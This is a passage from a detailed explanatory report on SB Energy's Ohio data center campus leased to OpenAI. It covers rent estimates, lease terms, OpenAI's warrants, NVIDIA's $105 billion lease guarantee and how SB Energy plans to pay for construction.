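Federal scientists could still use the campus as OpenAI's customers. A national laboratory could pay for access to OpenAI's models, or OpenAI could set aside some machines for government work. The department may also have negotiated computing time as part of the land lease, but it has not published the full terms. It could invite another developer to build elsewhere on the federal site, but that project would need its own power. The March suggestion was never a commitment, and the department would now need OpenAI's agreement to carry it out in any of the 17 buildings.

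### When does OpenAI start paying?

OpenAI will pay "only as completed capacity becomes available for lease". SB Energy therefore has to finance and finish each building before it collects any rent there. If a building is late, SB Energy will still owe interest on its construction loans.

The companies have not announced the rent, but SB Energy's backlog gives a rough idea. About $430 billion of it comes from data centers, as Latitude Media reported from the September filing. If Ohio's share matches its share of the company's 8,827 megawatts of computing capacity, the rent comes to:

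$430 billion × 8,024 ÷ 8,827 ≈ $391 billion
$391 billion ÷ 20 years ≈ $19.5 billion a year

That is about $1.15 billion a year for each building, so a six-month delay to one building would cost SB Energy roughly $575 million in rent that year. The estimate assumes that OpenAI pays about the same per megawatt in Ohio as tenants pay in Texas, which may be wrong.

At that rate, the first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, would cost OpenAI $1.6 billion to $2 billion a year, depending on where the power is measured. OpenAI would owe the full $19.5 billion a year only once SB Energy had finished all 17 buildings, which it plans to do in 2032.

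This arrangement puts most of the construction risk on SB Energy, and through it on SoftBank, its controlling owner. It also gives SB Energy a strong reason to finish on time.

### How could either side end a lease?

OpenAI can end a lease or claim a lesser remedy if SB Energy misses certain milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors' account of the filing. The leases also set milestones for connecting the buildings to water. In commercial leases, lesser remedies for delay often include a rent-free period or a payment from the landlord. OpenAI would probably prefer one of these if it still needed the computers, because no other developer could quickly replace a nearly finished building.

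Some of the most likely causes of delay are outside SB Energy's control. A SoftBank affiliate is developing the gas plants, AEP is building the transmission lines, and the Army Corps of Engineers has to approve work in streams and wetlands. Commercial leases often extend a landlord's deadlines for events it can't prevent, but they define those events very differently. If OpenAI's leases excuse delays by AEP or the gas developer, its right to leave is fairly narrow. Otherwise, OpenAI could back out of later buildings because a pipeline or power plant that SB Energy doesn't expect to own is late.

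SB Energy can also end a lease if the required credit support does not arrive by the deadline. Credit support is a promise by a financially strong company to cover certain losses if the tenant defaults. This right protects SB Energy from spending billions of dollars on a building backed only by OpenAI's promise to pay.

NVIDIA has agreed to provide this support for the first 4.25 GW-IT. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) reports that OpenAI must find another guarantor if NVIDIA declines to support the rest. If OpenAI couldn't find one in time, SB Energy could presumably end the leases on those eight buildings.

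Finding one could be hard. NVIDIA's guarantee for the first part is worth up to $105 billion. A promise of the same size per megawatt for the other eight buildings would come to:

$105 billion × 3,776 ÷ 4,248 ≈ $93 billion

Few companies could make that promise credibly, and most of those that could are OpenAI's competitors or already have large financial ties to it. So the leases on the second group of buildings are less certain than those on the first, even though OpenAI signed them all.

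### What OpenAI wants the capacity for

OpenAI says it is leasing the campus for "frontier training" and to meet growing demand for its products. Frontier training means developing new models at the limit of what AI can do. It often requires a very large number of processors working on the same task and constantly exchanging data, which is easier when they are close together. Answering users' questions also takes a lot of computing, but a company can spread that work across many sites.

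OpenAI could switch buildings between training models and running ChatGPT and Codex as its needs changed. If it found a way to train models with fewer processors, it could use the rest to run those products. The leases would become a burden only if OpenAI needed much less computing for both.

The rent is only part of what OpenAI's computers in Ohio will cost. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the first 4.25 GW-IT could bring the company as much as $200 billion in revenue, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer). By the estimate above, 20 years' rent for that capacity would be about $207 billion. Huang also expects OpenAI to upgrade the equipment repeatedly, so the hardware could cost well over the rent in those 20 years.

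### How OpenAI plans to pay

OpenAI expects to pay the rent from "the significant growth of our business" and from money it raises from investors, so it is relying on income it does not have yet. Huang said "OpenAI will pay the lease" when he rejected the idea that NVIDIA was financing its own customer.

OpenAI's annualized revenue, a month's revenue multiplied by 12, passed $20 billion in late 2025. The estimated rent for the full campus would have taken nearly all of that. It will take a smaller share in practice, because the company has grown since then and has about six years before the full rent is due. But OpenAI also has to pay its staff, buy or finance the processors and pay for its other data centers.

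OpenAI's other commitments include $38 billion to Amazon's cloud business over seven years and $22.4 billion for computing from the cloud company CoreWeave through 2029, according to Capacity, a trade outlet covering digital infrastructure. The estimated Ohio rent is more than six times those two contracts combined, even though the contracts include the computers. OpenAI has also agreed to buy 6 GW of processors from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, which it will have to install elsewhere because the Ohio campus will use only NVIDIA systems.

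OpenAI could owe the software company Oracle even more. Oracle expects annual revenue from its cloud infrastructure business to rise from $18 billion to $144 billion in 2030, and Capacity attributes almost all of that growth to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. If that is right, OpenAI's bill could exceed $100 billion a year by then.

If OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly than it expects, it would have to choose which of these commitments to cut. The later Ohio buildings would be tempting to cut, because OpenAI pays nothing for them until they are ready and SB Energy could easily miss a milestone. By contrast, cutting computing that already serves customers would immediately cost OpenAI revenue.

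### OpenAI's warrants

OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy SB Energy shares at a fixed price. SB Energy valued them at $3.6 billion when it issued them in January 2026 and at $5.5 billion on 30 June. OpenAI has about 4 million warrants, according to TechRepublic, so the June valuation averages about $1,375 per warrant.

OpenAI can't use any of the warrants yet. About 1.73 million will vest, or become usable, when SB Energy completes its share offering. Those were worth about $2.4 billion at the average value in June. The rest will vest in stages if SB Energy's market value reaches certain levels. In October, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might not list until 2027, which would also delay OpenAI's first shares.

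News reports differ on whether OpenAI received the warrants for its lease in Ohio or the one in Texas. The Next Web's *SB Energy gave OpenAI $5.5bn in warrants to sign a 20-year lease* presents them as payment for OpenAI's commitment to the Ohio campus. It relied on press reports from before SB Energy published its filing. w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026), which draws on the filing, describes them as part of the package OpenAI received for becoming the main tenant in Milam County, Texas.

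The filing, as w.media describes it, links the warrants to Texas rather than Ohio, and the dates are consistent with that. SB Energy issued the warrants in January, when OpenAI signed the Texas lease, and OpenAI did not sign the Ohio leases until August. Vesting also depends on the share offering and SB Energy's market value, with no reported link to construction in Ohio.

The Ohio leases could still affect what the warrants are worth. The leases account for most of SB Energy's expected income, so they could help its market value reach the levels at which more warrants vest. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to sign the leases, beyond its need for computers.

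There is little sign so far that the leases made the warrants more valuable. SB Energy recorded a $1.2 billion increase in the value of its warrants over the first nine months of 2026, according to Quartr's summary of the November amendment, down from an increase of about $1.9 billion by the end of June. If OpenAI's warrants account for the whole change, their value on 30 September was:

$3.6 billion + $1.2 billion = $4.8 billion

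On that estimate, the warrants lost about $700 million in value during the quarter in which OpenAI signed the Ohio leases.

When a company gives a customer something valuable and gets no separate product or service in return, US accounting rules generally require it to treat the gift as a price cut. For example, a landlord who gives a new tenant $10,000 to sign a $100,000 lease has in effect agreed to $90,000. SB Energy will therefore treat the warrants as a discount, subtracting their cost from the rent it reports as revenue, spread over the life of the lease. OpenAI will still pay the full rent in cash.

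The size of the discount depends on which lease the warrants belong to. The Texas lease would bring in about $37 billion in total, estimated by the same method as for Ohio, so warrants worth $3.6 billion would be a discount of about 10%. Spread over the Ohio leases, they would be a discount of less than 1%. SB Energy gave OpenAI a sizable incentive to become its first major data center tenant, and no comparable incentive has emerged for Ohio.

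The warrants let SB Energy avoid paying cash, but much of their cost should fall on its existing owners, above all SoftBank, because new investors can read about the warrants in the filing and offer less for the shares. The Next Web, by contrast, argues that the warrants cost SB Energy nothing today and that people who buy shares in the offering will bear the cost.

### How dependent is SB Energy on OpenAI?

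SB Energy tells investors that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, as quoted in International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026). It warns that its near-term revenue, the financing of its projects and its development plans all depend heavily on OpenAI keeping to its agreements. The numbers are even starker than the wording. With Ohio's 8,024 megawatts and Milam County's 753, OpenAI's share of SB Energy's computing capacity is:

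(8,024 + 753) ÷ 8,827 ≈ 99.4%

SoftBank is the customer for the other 50 megawatts, at the small Cosmos campus in Texas. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI is the customer for all three campuses, but SB Energy names SoftBank as the Cosmos customer in its filing. Either way, SB Energy has so far leased data center space only to its own investors.

This weakens the leases as evidence of demand. TechRepublic argues that OpenAI's commitment gives investors "a powerful demand signal" before the buildings earn any money. The signal would be stronger if OpenAI had no shares in SB Energy and had not received warrants worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also invested personally in SB Energy early on, according to International Business Times. If he has kept his shares, he has a personal interest in SB Energy's success as well as OpenAI's.

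SB Energy has also agreed to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028. That is about $224,000 for each of the 223 employees SB Energy had when it filed, which is a lot for office software. The company may plan to hire many more people or use OpenAI's models heavily in its engineering work, but it may also have agreed to the purchase partly to win OpenAI as a tenant.

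Besides a complete default, SB Energy faces the risk that OpenAI will ask for lower rent or a slower schedule, which it would find hard to refuse a customer with 99% of its capacity. OpenAI has some reason not to push too hard, because it would lose money on its shares and warrants if SB Energy failed. But the warrants are worth only a little over 1% of the estimated Ohio rent, so OpenAI could save far more on the rent than it lost on the warrants.

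### Could SB Energy find another tenant?

The main reason to think SB Energy could replace OpenAI is that large sites with power are scarce. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Elon Musk, whose company operates large AI data centers, wrote in late November that rental prices for "large, coherent blocks of compute" were rising while prices for small amounts were falling. Other AI companies are also signing large contracts. In September, International Business Times reported that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had secured $35 billion of computing.

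SB Energy could divide the 17 buildings among several replacement tenants instead of finding one for the whole campus, and the separate leases should make this easier. Pike County's proposed tax terms would probably not prevent this. The county drafted them to cover SB Energy's "successors and assigns" as well as its tenants, so a new tenant would not necessarily need a new tax deal.

If OpenAI defaulted, NVIDIA would have good reason to help find a new tenant, because it could owe money under its guarantee and would want another company to keep buying processors for the site. But NVIDIA would also limit the choice of tenants. Its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the campus as capacity reserved exclusively for NVIDIA systems, with OpenAI as the tenant. This suggests that a new tenant would have to use NVIDIA equipment too. Most AI companies already do, but the condition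 would make the site less attractive to Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips and are among the few companies rich enough to take several buildings.

The timing of a default could be a bigger problem. OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI falls or investors stop funding it, and either could also hurt other possible tenants. SB Energy would then be offering up to 8 GW-IT when few companies wanted more capacity. Prices in late 2026 are a poor guide to what it could charge in those conditions. But if OpenAI failed because it had lost customers to competitors, those competitors might need the buildings.

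If OpenAI left, the first buildings would be the easiest to lease again, because they can run largely on existing transmission lines. The later buildings depend on gas plants and new lines, and until those are ready, SB Energy could offer a replacement tenant little more than OpenAI's place in the queue for power.

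## What does NVIDIA's $105 billion guarantee cover?

NVIDIA has promised to pay SB Energy up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults on its leases for the first nine Ohio buildings and SB Energy can't recover enough by leasing or selling the buildings to someone else. NVIDIA signed the guarantees in August 2026. They don't cover construction costs, and each one generally takes effect only when its lease begins, in 2028 at the earliest.

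### Why OpenAI needed a guarantor

A developer usually borrows much of the cost of a building against the rent its tenant has agreed to pay, so lenders study the tenant as closely as the building. OpenAI is a hard tenant to lend against. According to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), it was still unprofitable in August and had no investment-grade credit rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. It only began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in 2023, so lenders have just a few years of revenue to judge whether it can pay rent for 20 years.

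NVIDIA gives much the same explanation, arguing that leading AI labs have plenty of customers but are growing faster than their finances and credit histories can support. NVIDIA, which doesn't have this problem, earned $59.7 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to its quarterly report filed on 26 August (NVIDIA, 2026).

NVIDIA attached a template of the guarantee to that report, with many terms blacked out. In the template, SB Energy's landlord company agrees to sign the lease "if and only if" NVIDIA provides the guarantee. The tenant's parent company also guarantees everything the tenant owes. NVIDIA removed the parent's name, but it is almost certainly OpenAI's main company, since the tenant is an OpenAI affiliate. SB Energy can therefore pursue OpenAI's main company for unpaid rent, even if the affiliate has few assets.

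### When each guarantee starts

Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease it supports begins. NVIDIA expects the first to start in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from about February 2028 to January 2029, and the rest to follow by 2030. Its total exposure will rise in steps as SB Energy finishes the buildings. If all nine had equal shares of the cap, each would add:

$105 billion ÷ 9 ≈ $11.7 billion

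NVIDIA also owes no shortfall payment until the building meets the "ready for service" conditions in its lease. The template applies this rule even if the lease has already ended, as though NVIDIA were the tenant. If OpenAI went bankrupt while a building was half finished, SB Energy would apparently have to complete the building before claiming payment.

There may be exceptions. The template defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment", a payment connected with a lease that ends before the building is ready, but NVIDIA blacked out the amount and most of the surrounding terms. SB Energy and NVIDIA can also agree to abandon a building that is no longer worth finishing, which would end the guarantee for that building.

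### What has to go wrong before NVIDIA pays

The guarantee can be triggered only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes under a lease. In either case, SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to use that right, so one late payment would not be enough.

SB Energy first has to tell NVIDIA about the default and give it a chance to pay on OpenAI's behalf. If nobody fixes the problem, SB Energy sends a formal notice, and NVIDIA gets time to check that the conditions are met. NVIDIA pays certain costs during that period, but SB Energy must first use OpenAI's security deposit and any reserve account set up for loan payments.

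SB Energy must also seek payment from OpenAI's parent and any insurance for lost rent while it claims from NVIDIA. Whatever it collects from them reduces NVIDIA's maximum liability dollar for dollar. These steps make it unlikely that NVIDIA would have to pay because of a brief cash shortage or a billing dispute.

### NVIDIA's choices after a default

NVIDIA, not SB Energy, normally decides what happens next. It has five choices:

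| Choice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Take over the lease | NVIDIA or a company it names becomes the tenant. NVIDIA owes no shortfall payment. |
| Find a new tenant | SB Energy must make commercially reasonable efforts to lease the building again. |
| Sell | SB Energy puts the property up for sale. |
| End the lease | NVIDIA lets SB Energy terminate OpenAI's lease. |
| Wait | NVIDIA delays the decision for up to a year and pays certain costs. It can switch to another choice at any time. |

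Taking over a lease would make sense for NVIDIA if computing capacity were still scarce, because it could pass the building to another customer and keep selling hardware for it. By July, NVIDIA had already committed about $20 billion to data center leases elsewhere, which it expects to reassign to other companies.

Taking over the lease could also cost NVIDIA more than a shortfall payment. The cap limits what SB Energy can claim under the guarantees, but a new tenant would normally owe rent for the rest of the term. NVIDIA blacked out the takeover terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it could leave the lease early.

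SB Energy's lenders have to accept these choices as well, because the template requires any agreement with a lender that holds a claim on the building to leave NVIDIA's rights intact. A lender that wanted a quick sale might therefore have to wait while NVIDIA looked for a tenant.

### How the shortfall works

The contracts set a guaranteed minimum value for each building. If SB Energy finds a new tenant or a buyer, NVIDIA pays the difference between that value and what SB Energy recovers. Here is an example with invented numbers, in billions of dollars:

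Guaranteed minimum value: 10
Recovered through a new lease: 7
NVIDIA pays: 10 − 7 = 3

If the new lease were worth 12, NVIDIA would pay nothing. If SB Energy recovered nothing, NVIDIA would pay the full 10.

The real formula is more complicated, and NVIDIA has not published it. NVIDIA also withheld the schedule of guaranteed values and the discount rate, which presumably converts future rent into today's value. A higher discount rate would lower the calculated value of a replacement lease, which would probably increase NVIDIA's payment.

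OpenAI's failure to pay can trigger NVIDIA's guarantee, but the main payment depends on how much the building is worth without OpenAI. NVIDIA may also have to cover some lease and power payments while it decides what to do. Two news reports describe the guarantee differently, and each is partly right. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, says NVIDIA is guaranteeing the value of the data centers, while State of AI's headline says it is guaranteeing OpenAI's rent.

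The guaranteed values include power and transmission costs as well as the buildings. According to the template, an affiliate of the landlord will buy electricity for the campus and guarantee to the grid company that the necessary transmission upgrades will be completed. If OpenAI defaults, NVIDIA's money could help that affiliate meet these obligations. But NVIDIA owes the money to the landlord, not to AEP or its customers, so AEP would still need its own security.

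### How large is $105 billion?

Spread over the capacity it supports, the cap comes to:

$105 billion ÷ 4.25 GW-IT ≈ $24.7 billion per GW-IT

This is a ceiling on the guarantees, not a forecast of what NVIDIA will lose. NVIDIA would have to pay all of it only if OpenAI defaulted on every lease when the guaranteed values were at their highest and SB Energy recovered almost nothing. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there was a 20% chance of such a default and SB Energy could recover 60% of the guaranteed value. The expected loss would then be:

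0.20 × 0.40 × $105 billion = $8.4 billion

Even that figure could be too high, because OpenAI might default on only some of the leases, or only late in their terms. It could also be too low if nobody wanted the buildings.

By the previous section's estimate, the nine buildings would bring in about $207 billion in rent over 20 years, roughly twice the guarantee's $105 billion cap. But later payments are worth less than immediate ones, so at a 7% discount rate the rent would be worth about $110 billion when the leases began, close to the cap. The guarantee could therefore replace most of the rent's value to a lender, although both the rent and the discount rate are assumptions, and part of the cap is for power and transmission.

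The cap is large even for NVIDIA. Its earlier guarantees for data center leases had a combined maximum of $3.5 billion, so the Ohio guarantee raised the total about thirtyfold, to $108.5 billion. NVIDIA had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities in July. At its current pace, a year's profits would probably cover the full $105 billion, but profits would be lower in the kind of AI slump that might also ruin OpenAI. The investment bank Saxo raised the same concern about NVIDIA's wider commitments, as reported in *Nvidia’s massive future spending commitments ‘make the company’s risk profile more complex’* (Edwards, 2026).

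### How the exposure falls, and when it ends

NVIDIA's exposure on each building shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. If the guaranteed amount fell evenly over 20 years, half would remain after a decade, but the actual decline may be faster or slower. Because the leases start at different times, its total exposure will probably peak around 2030, when the last of the nine buildings opens, and then decline.

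A guarantee can last up to 20 years from the start of its lease, but several events would end it sooner. The most likely is OpenAI obtaining a high enough credit rating, though NVIDIA has not published the rating required. OpenAI could also replace the guarantee with a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or a similar commitment from a highly rated institution. NVIDIA would also be released if a new tenant with a high enough rating took over the lease.

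The guarantee therefore works mainly as a substitute for a credit rating, as State of AI argues. It covers the years when lenders trust OpenAI least, and NVIDIA can withdraw once OpenAI no longer needs it.

OpenAI can end a lease if SB Energy misses certain milestones, and NVIDIA's guarantee ends with the lease. A long enough delay could therefore leave SB Energy without a tenant or a guarantor.

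### OpenAI's promise to repay NVIDIA

OpenAI has agreed to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid", according to State of AI's quotation from the Form 8-K (a notice of major events) that NVIDIA filed on 17 August. State of AI considers this promise nearly worthless because it comes due only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent.

That is right if OpenAI collapses, because NVIDIA would probably have to compete with other creditors for whatever was left. Under the template, NVIDIA's claims also rank behind the landlord's until the landlord has received the full shortfall. NVIDIA warns investors that it might not get its money back "promptly or in full".

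But OpenAI could also miss payments without being insolvent. It might run short of cash and recover later, or decide that the Ohio buildings were no longer worth the rent. The promise matters in those cases because OpenAI couldn't abandon a lease and leave NVIDIA to pay. It also gives NVIDIA a claim in any reorganization that OpenAI survives.

### What NVIDIA gets in return

NVIDIA gets a campus that will use its hardware almost exclusively. Under the template, the buildings must use NVIDIA's designs for AI computing for at least 20 years after each lease begins, with "limited exceptions" that NVIDIA has not described.

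NVIDIA estimates that the first 4.25 GW-IT would hold about 1.5 million of its processors and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of hardware. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per processor, including the rest of the system. Nobody has announced a binding order for the later upgrades that NVIDIA expects.

Even one generation would bring in more than the guarantee's cap. NVIDIA keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products:

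$150–200 billion × 0.75 ≈ $113–150 billion

This comparison makes the deal look better than it is, because OpenAI would probably have bought much of that hardware anyway. NVIDIA says OpenAI already plans to use about 12 GW of NVIDIA systems through 2030, including the first part of the Ohio campus. NVIDIA gains from the guarantee only the sales it would otherwise have lost, either because SB Energy could not have financed the buildings or because OpenAI would have filled some of them with other companies' chips.

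Without the deal, NVIDIA could have lost sales to rival chips. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* notes that the deal closes the largest campus in OpenAI's pipeline to the chip companies AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI is also developing its own chips, and The Information reported on the first, nicknamed Jalapeño, about a week after the Ohio announcement. The 20-year commitment would presumably keep that chip off the campus too, unless an exception applied.

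The exclusivity may last longer than NVIDIA's risk. If OpenAI earned a satisfactory rating in 2031, the guarantees would end with more than 15 years left on the hardware commitment. It is unclear from the published template whether that commitment survives the end of the guarantee, and the leases may contain a similar commitment.

### The option on the other eight buildings

NVIDIA can choose to support the remaining 3.75 GW-IT in phases, but it has no obligation to. The $105 billion cap covers only the first nine buildings. Under the template, the total can change if NVIDIA adds more guarantees.

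The option lets NVIDIA see how OpenAI's business develops before deciding whether to extend its support. If OpenAI is thriving but still lacks a good credit rating, NVIDIA could extend its support at little risk and sell more hardware. If OpenAI is struggling, NVIDIA would have less reason to help, just when SB Energy's lenders would most want a guarantor.

### Why the guarantee shrank from a reported $250 billion

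*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that NVIDIA was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the whole Ohio campus, plus $350 billion in financing for the chips. According to State of AI, by 14 August the Wall Street Journal was reporting a guarantee of under $120 billion for the first phase only, after investors had objected to the risk. Three days later, NVIDIA announced a $105 billion guarantee. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) linked the $145 billion drop from the original report to worries about artificial demand for chips.

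Most of that gap comes from covering fewer buildings. At the originally reported rate, support for 4.25 GW-IT would have been:

$250 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ $133 billion

On that basis, leaving out the second group of buildings accounts for about $117 billion of the reduction, and lower support per GW-IT accounts for the other $28 billion. NVIDIA could add back much of the $117 billion by using its option. For now, the smaller scope reduces its risk, because it can decide later with better information.

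### Is this circular financing?

Critics call a deal circular when a seller pays or supports its own customers so they can buy its products. The seller's revenue then looks like evidence of demand, although some of it depends on the seller's own money. In Ohio, NVIDIA is supporting construction of buildings that OpenAI must fill with NVIDIA hardware, and has also agreed to buy shares in SB Energy.

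NVIDIA replies that OpenAI will pay the lease. It says the guarantee secures land and power in advance, like reserving scarce parts from suppliers, because land and power limit how much hardware its customers can install. If OpenAI leaves, NVIDIA expects to find another user, because many companies already write their software for CUDA, its programming platform.

The reply is correct about the cash, because the guarantee moves no money from NVIDIA to OpenAI or SB Energy as long as OpenAI pays. It also doesn't finance the processors, so OpenAI has to find the money for them elsewhere. This arrangement is much less circular than one in which a seller lends a customer the purchase price.

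The stronger version of the criticism, which is about credit, remains unanswered. SB Energy's landlord companies would not sign the leases without NVIDIA's guarantee, so NVIDIA's Ohio sales depend partly on its own promise to cover losses. If NVIDIA sold the first generation of hardware for the site over three years, it would bring in $50 billion to $67 billion a year, about 13% to 17% of its current annual revenue pace of $385 billion.

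The guarantee creates artificial demand if no lender would otherwise finance this much capacity for OpenAI. If OpenAI would have leased similar capacity elsewhere, NVIDIA has mostly influenced the location and the choice of chips. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because OpenAI has other large computing contracts that don't depend on this guarantee, but few sites could offer it 8 GW-IT.

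The financing of the processors will be an important test of the charge of circularity. In August, NVIDIA signed preliminary agreements with large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. The firms are supposed to judge each project independently, but NVIDIA may guarantee part of the value of some of them. The charge will look weaker if outside lenders finance OpenAI's Ohio hardware at their own risk. If NVIDIA has to guarantee that debt too, it will be backing both the buildings and the purchase of its own products.

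NVIDIA's argument about finding another tenant is also untested. State of AI points out that no AI campus of several gigawatts has ever come back on the market, so there is no comparable deal for estimating how much could be recovered. If its processors were still scarce, NVIDIA could offer a new tenant quick delivery along with the building, which an ordinary guarantor couldn't do, but this advantage would largely disappear in a slump.

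### What the guarantee does for SoftBank

NVIDIA's guarantee lets SoftBank finance its subsidiary's campus without guaranteeing OpenAI's rent itself. A SoftBank guarantee would also have reassured lenders less, because SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI. If OpenAI collapsed, SoftBank would lose money just as lenders turned to it to pay.

The guarantee should also lower SB Energy's borrowing costs. An interest rate one percentage point lower would save $100 million a year on every $10 billion of debt. As the controlling shareholder, SoftBank would get much of the benefit through the value of its shares. The template also lets SB Energy sell a leased building and keep the right to NVIDIA's payments, which could help it raise money later.

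In return, SB Energy can't change the leases or the related power contracts without NVIDIA's written consent. If it does so anyway, NVIDIA isn't liable for the new terms. The consent requirement could help SB Energy if OpenAI demands lower rent, because SB Energy could answer that NVIDIA has to agree. But it could also delay a compromise that SB Energy needed to keep its only large tenant.

### The risks that stay with SB Energy

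The guarantee gives SB Energy little protection before a lease begins, when the building earns no rent. NVIDIA has not promised to pay if construction costs rise, permits are late or AEP's lines aren't ready. In its quarterly report, the company lists power shortages, permitting delays and community opposition as reasons the campus might not open on schedule, and says it may have little control over them.

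Suppose SB Energy borrows $8 billion for one building at 7% interest and finishes it on time, but the gas plants are a year late. If the building can't meet its ready-for-service conditions without that power, SB Energy owes:

$8 billion × 0.07 = $560 million in interest

NVIDIA would owe no shortfall payment. These figures are invented, but the same could happen with any building after the first phase.

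Lenders may therefore want a second guarantee that covers the construction period. The template refers to an unnamed "Landlord Guarantor", a company that apparently guarantees the landlord's obligations. This is probably SB Energy's main company, since the template describes it as controlling the landlord's affiliates. If so, lenders might not be able to pursue a claim on an unfinished building beyond SB Energy. SoftBank could still lose the value of its shares, but it would owe the lenders money only if it had signed its own guarantee.

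## How will SB Energy pay for the campus?

SB Energy will have to borrow most of the money. The company expects its contracted projects to need about $176 billion over roughly six years, almost all of it for data centers. At the end of September 2026, it had just under $1 billion that it could spend freely. Its planned share offering, which could raise $5 billion to $7 billion, was still pending in early December.

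### What will the campus cost?

In its November amendment, SB Energy puts the cost of its contracted data centers at $173 billion, according to Quartr's summary. That appears to cover the two Texas projects as well as Ohio. If every megawatt of computing capacity costs the same, Ohio's share is:

$173 billion × 8,024 ÷ 8,827 ≈ $157 billion

That comes to about $9.3 billion for each of the 17 buildings, or $19.6 billion per GW-IT. The true share could be higher, because SB Energy has already built part of the Texas projects and may have left that spending out. It could also be lower if repeating one design 17 times saves money.

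The $157 billion is for land, power and shell, plus the cooling and electrical equipment, but not OpenAI's computers. Scaling up NVIDIA's estimate for the first 4.25 GW-IT, one generation of its hardware for the full campus would cost $283 billion to $378 billion. Adding the power plants and lines gives a rough total:

| Part | Estimated cost | Who is supposed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 17 data center buildings | $157 billion | SB Energy |
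| First generation of computers | $283–378 billion | OpenAI |
| Gas plants | $33.3 billion | Japan |
| AEP's transmission lines | $4.2 billion | SB Energy |
| Total | about $480–570 billion | |

Masayoshi Son's figure of $500 billion for the initial investment falls within this range, so he was probably counting the computers and power plants, most of which SoftBank and SB Energy don't plan to buy. His eventual total of $1.5 trillion would make sense only if OpenAI replaced the computers several times or the campus grew well beyond 10 GW.

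It is unclear how SB Energy's estimate accounts for AEP's transmission lines. Data centers make up $173 billion of the $176 billion total, which leaves $3 billion for everything else. That is less than the $4.2 billion SB Energy has promised for transmission. SB Energy may count the lines as a data center cost, or it may expect AEP to build them first and recover the money through later bills.

### Who has invested so far?

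Bloomberg reported that SB Energy raised more than $1.8 billion for its data center plans in the year to May 2026. Ares provided $800 million in 2025, and SoftBank and OpenAI added $500 million each in January 2026. The January money was meant to support SB Energy's growth as a data center developer and operator, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026). SB Energy could therefore spend it in Texas as well as Ohio.

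Ares bought redeemable preferred shares in SB Energy, its third financing of the company since 2020, according to *OpenAI And SoftBank To Invest $1B In SB Energy* (Shekhawat, 2026). These shares are more like a loan than ordinary stock is, because their holders usually collect a fixed dividend and the company can or must buy the shares back on agreed terms. SB Energy may therefore have to return the $800 million while it is still building in Ohio.

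OpenAI's $500 million will give it a single-digit percentage of SB Energy after the offering, not counting its warrants. That estimate comes from a Wall Street Journal report cited in *软银旗下SB Energy加速IPO进程，数据中心积压合同超4000亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

NVIDIA has agreed to invest $3 billion in SB Energy through two deals of $1.5 billion each. One is a private placement, a direct sale of shares that would close alongside the public offering, so delaying the offering would also delay this money. The other is a prepaid forward contract, in which NVIDIA pays first and receives its shares later. NVIDIA's shares would be a separate class without voting rights, so its investment would not weaken SoftBank's control.

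In the private placement, NVIDIA would pay the same price as the public, according to w.media. But 金融界 reported that one of the two deals gives NVIDIA a 10% discount, which would presumably be the prepaid forward. At that discount, $1.5 billion buys shares worth:

$1.5 billion ÷ 0.9 ≈ $1.67 billion

NVIDIA would start with a paper gain of about $167 million, at the expense of the other shareholders.

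Reports conflict on how much NVIDIA plans to invest in total. In September, *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑* reported that NVIDIA had cut its planned investment from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. SB Energy's November amendment still included both deals, so the lower figure probably left out one of them.

Together, the four investors have provided or promised about $4.8 billion. That is roughly half the estimated cost of one Ohio building.

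### What do SB Energy's accounts show?

SB Energy still earns nearly all its revenue from solar power and batteries. Google, for example, buys power for a data center from a 900-megawatt SB Energy solar farm in Texas, according to SiliconANGLE. SB Energy expected its first data center rent to come from Texas in late 2026.

Its revenue fell from $232.2 million in 2024 to $213.5 million in 2025. It then rose 66.4% in the first half of 2026, to $138.7 million, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). The growth did not last. For the first nine months, revenue was $177.1 million, up only 8% from a year earlier. Subtracting the first half from the nine-month totals shows what happened over the summer:

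July–September 2025: $164.1 million − $83.3 million = $80.8 million
July–September 2026: $177.1 million − $138.7 million = $38.4 million

Revenue for the quarter fell by more than half. This is surprising for a solar company, because panels produce the most power in summer. Some of the 2025 revenue may have come from one-time items.

SB Energy lost $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026, 23 times its revenue. About $1.9 billion of the loss came from an increase in the value of OpenAI's warrants. SB Energy has to treat the warrants as a debt because it may have to sell its shares to OpenAI for less than they are worth. If SB Energy's estimated share price rises, this debt grows and the company records a loss, although it pays no cash.

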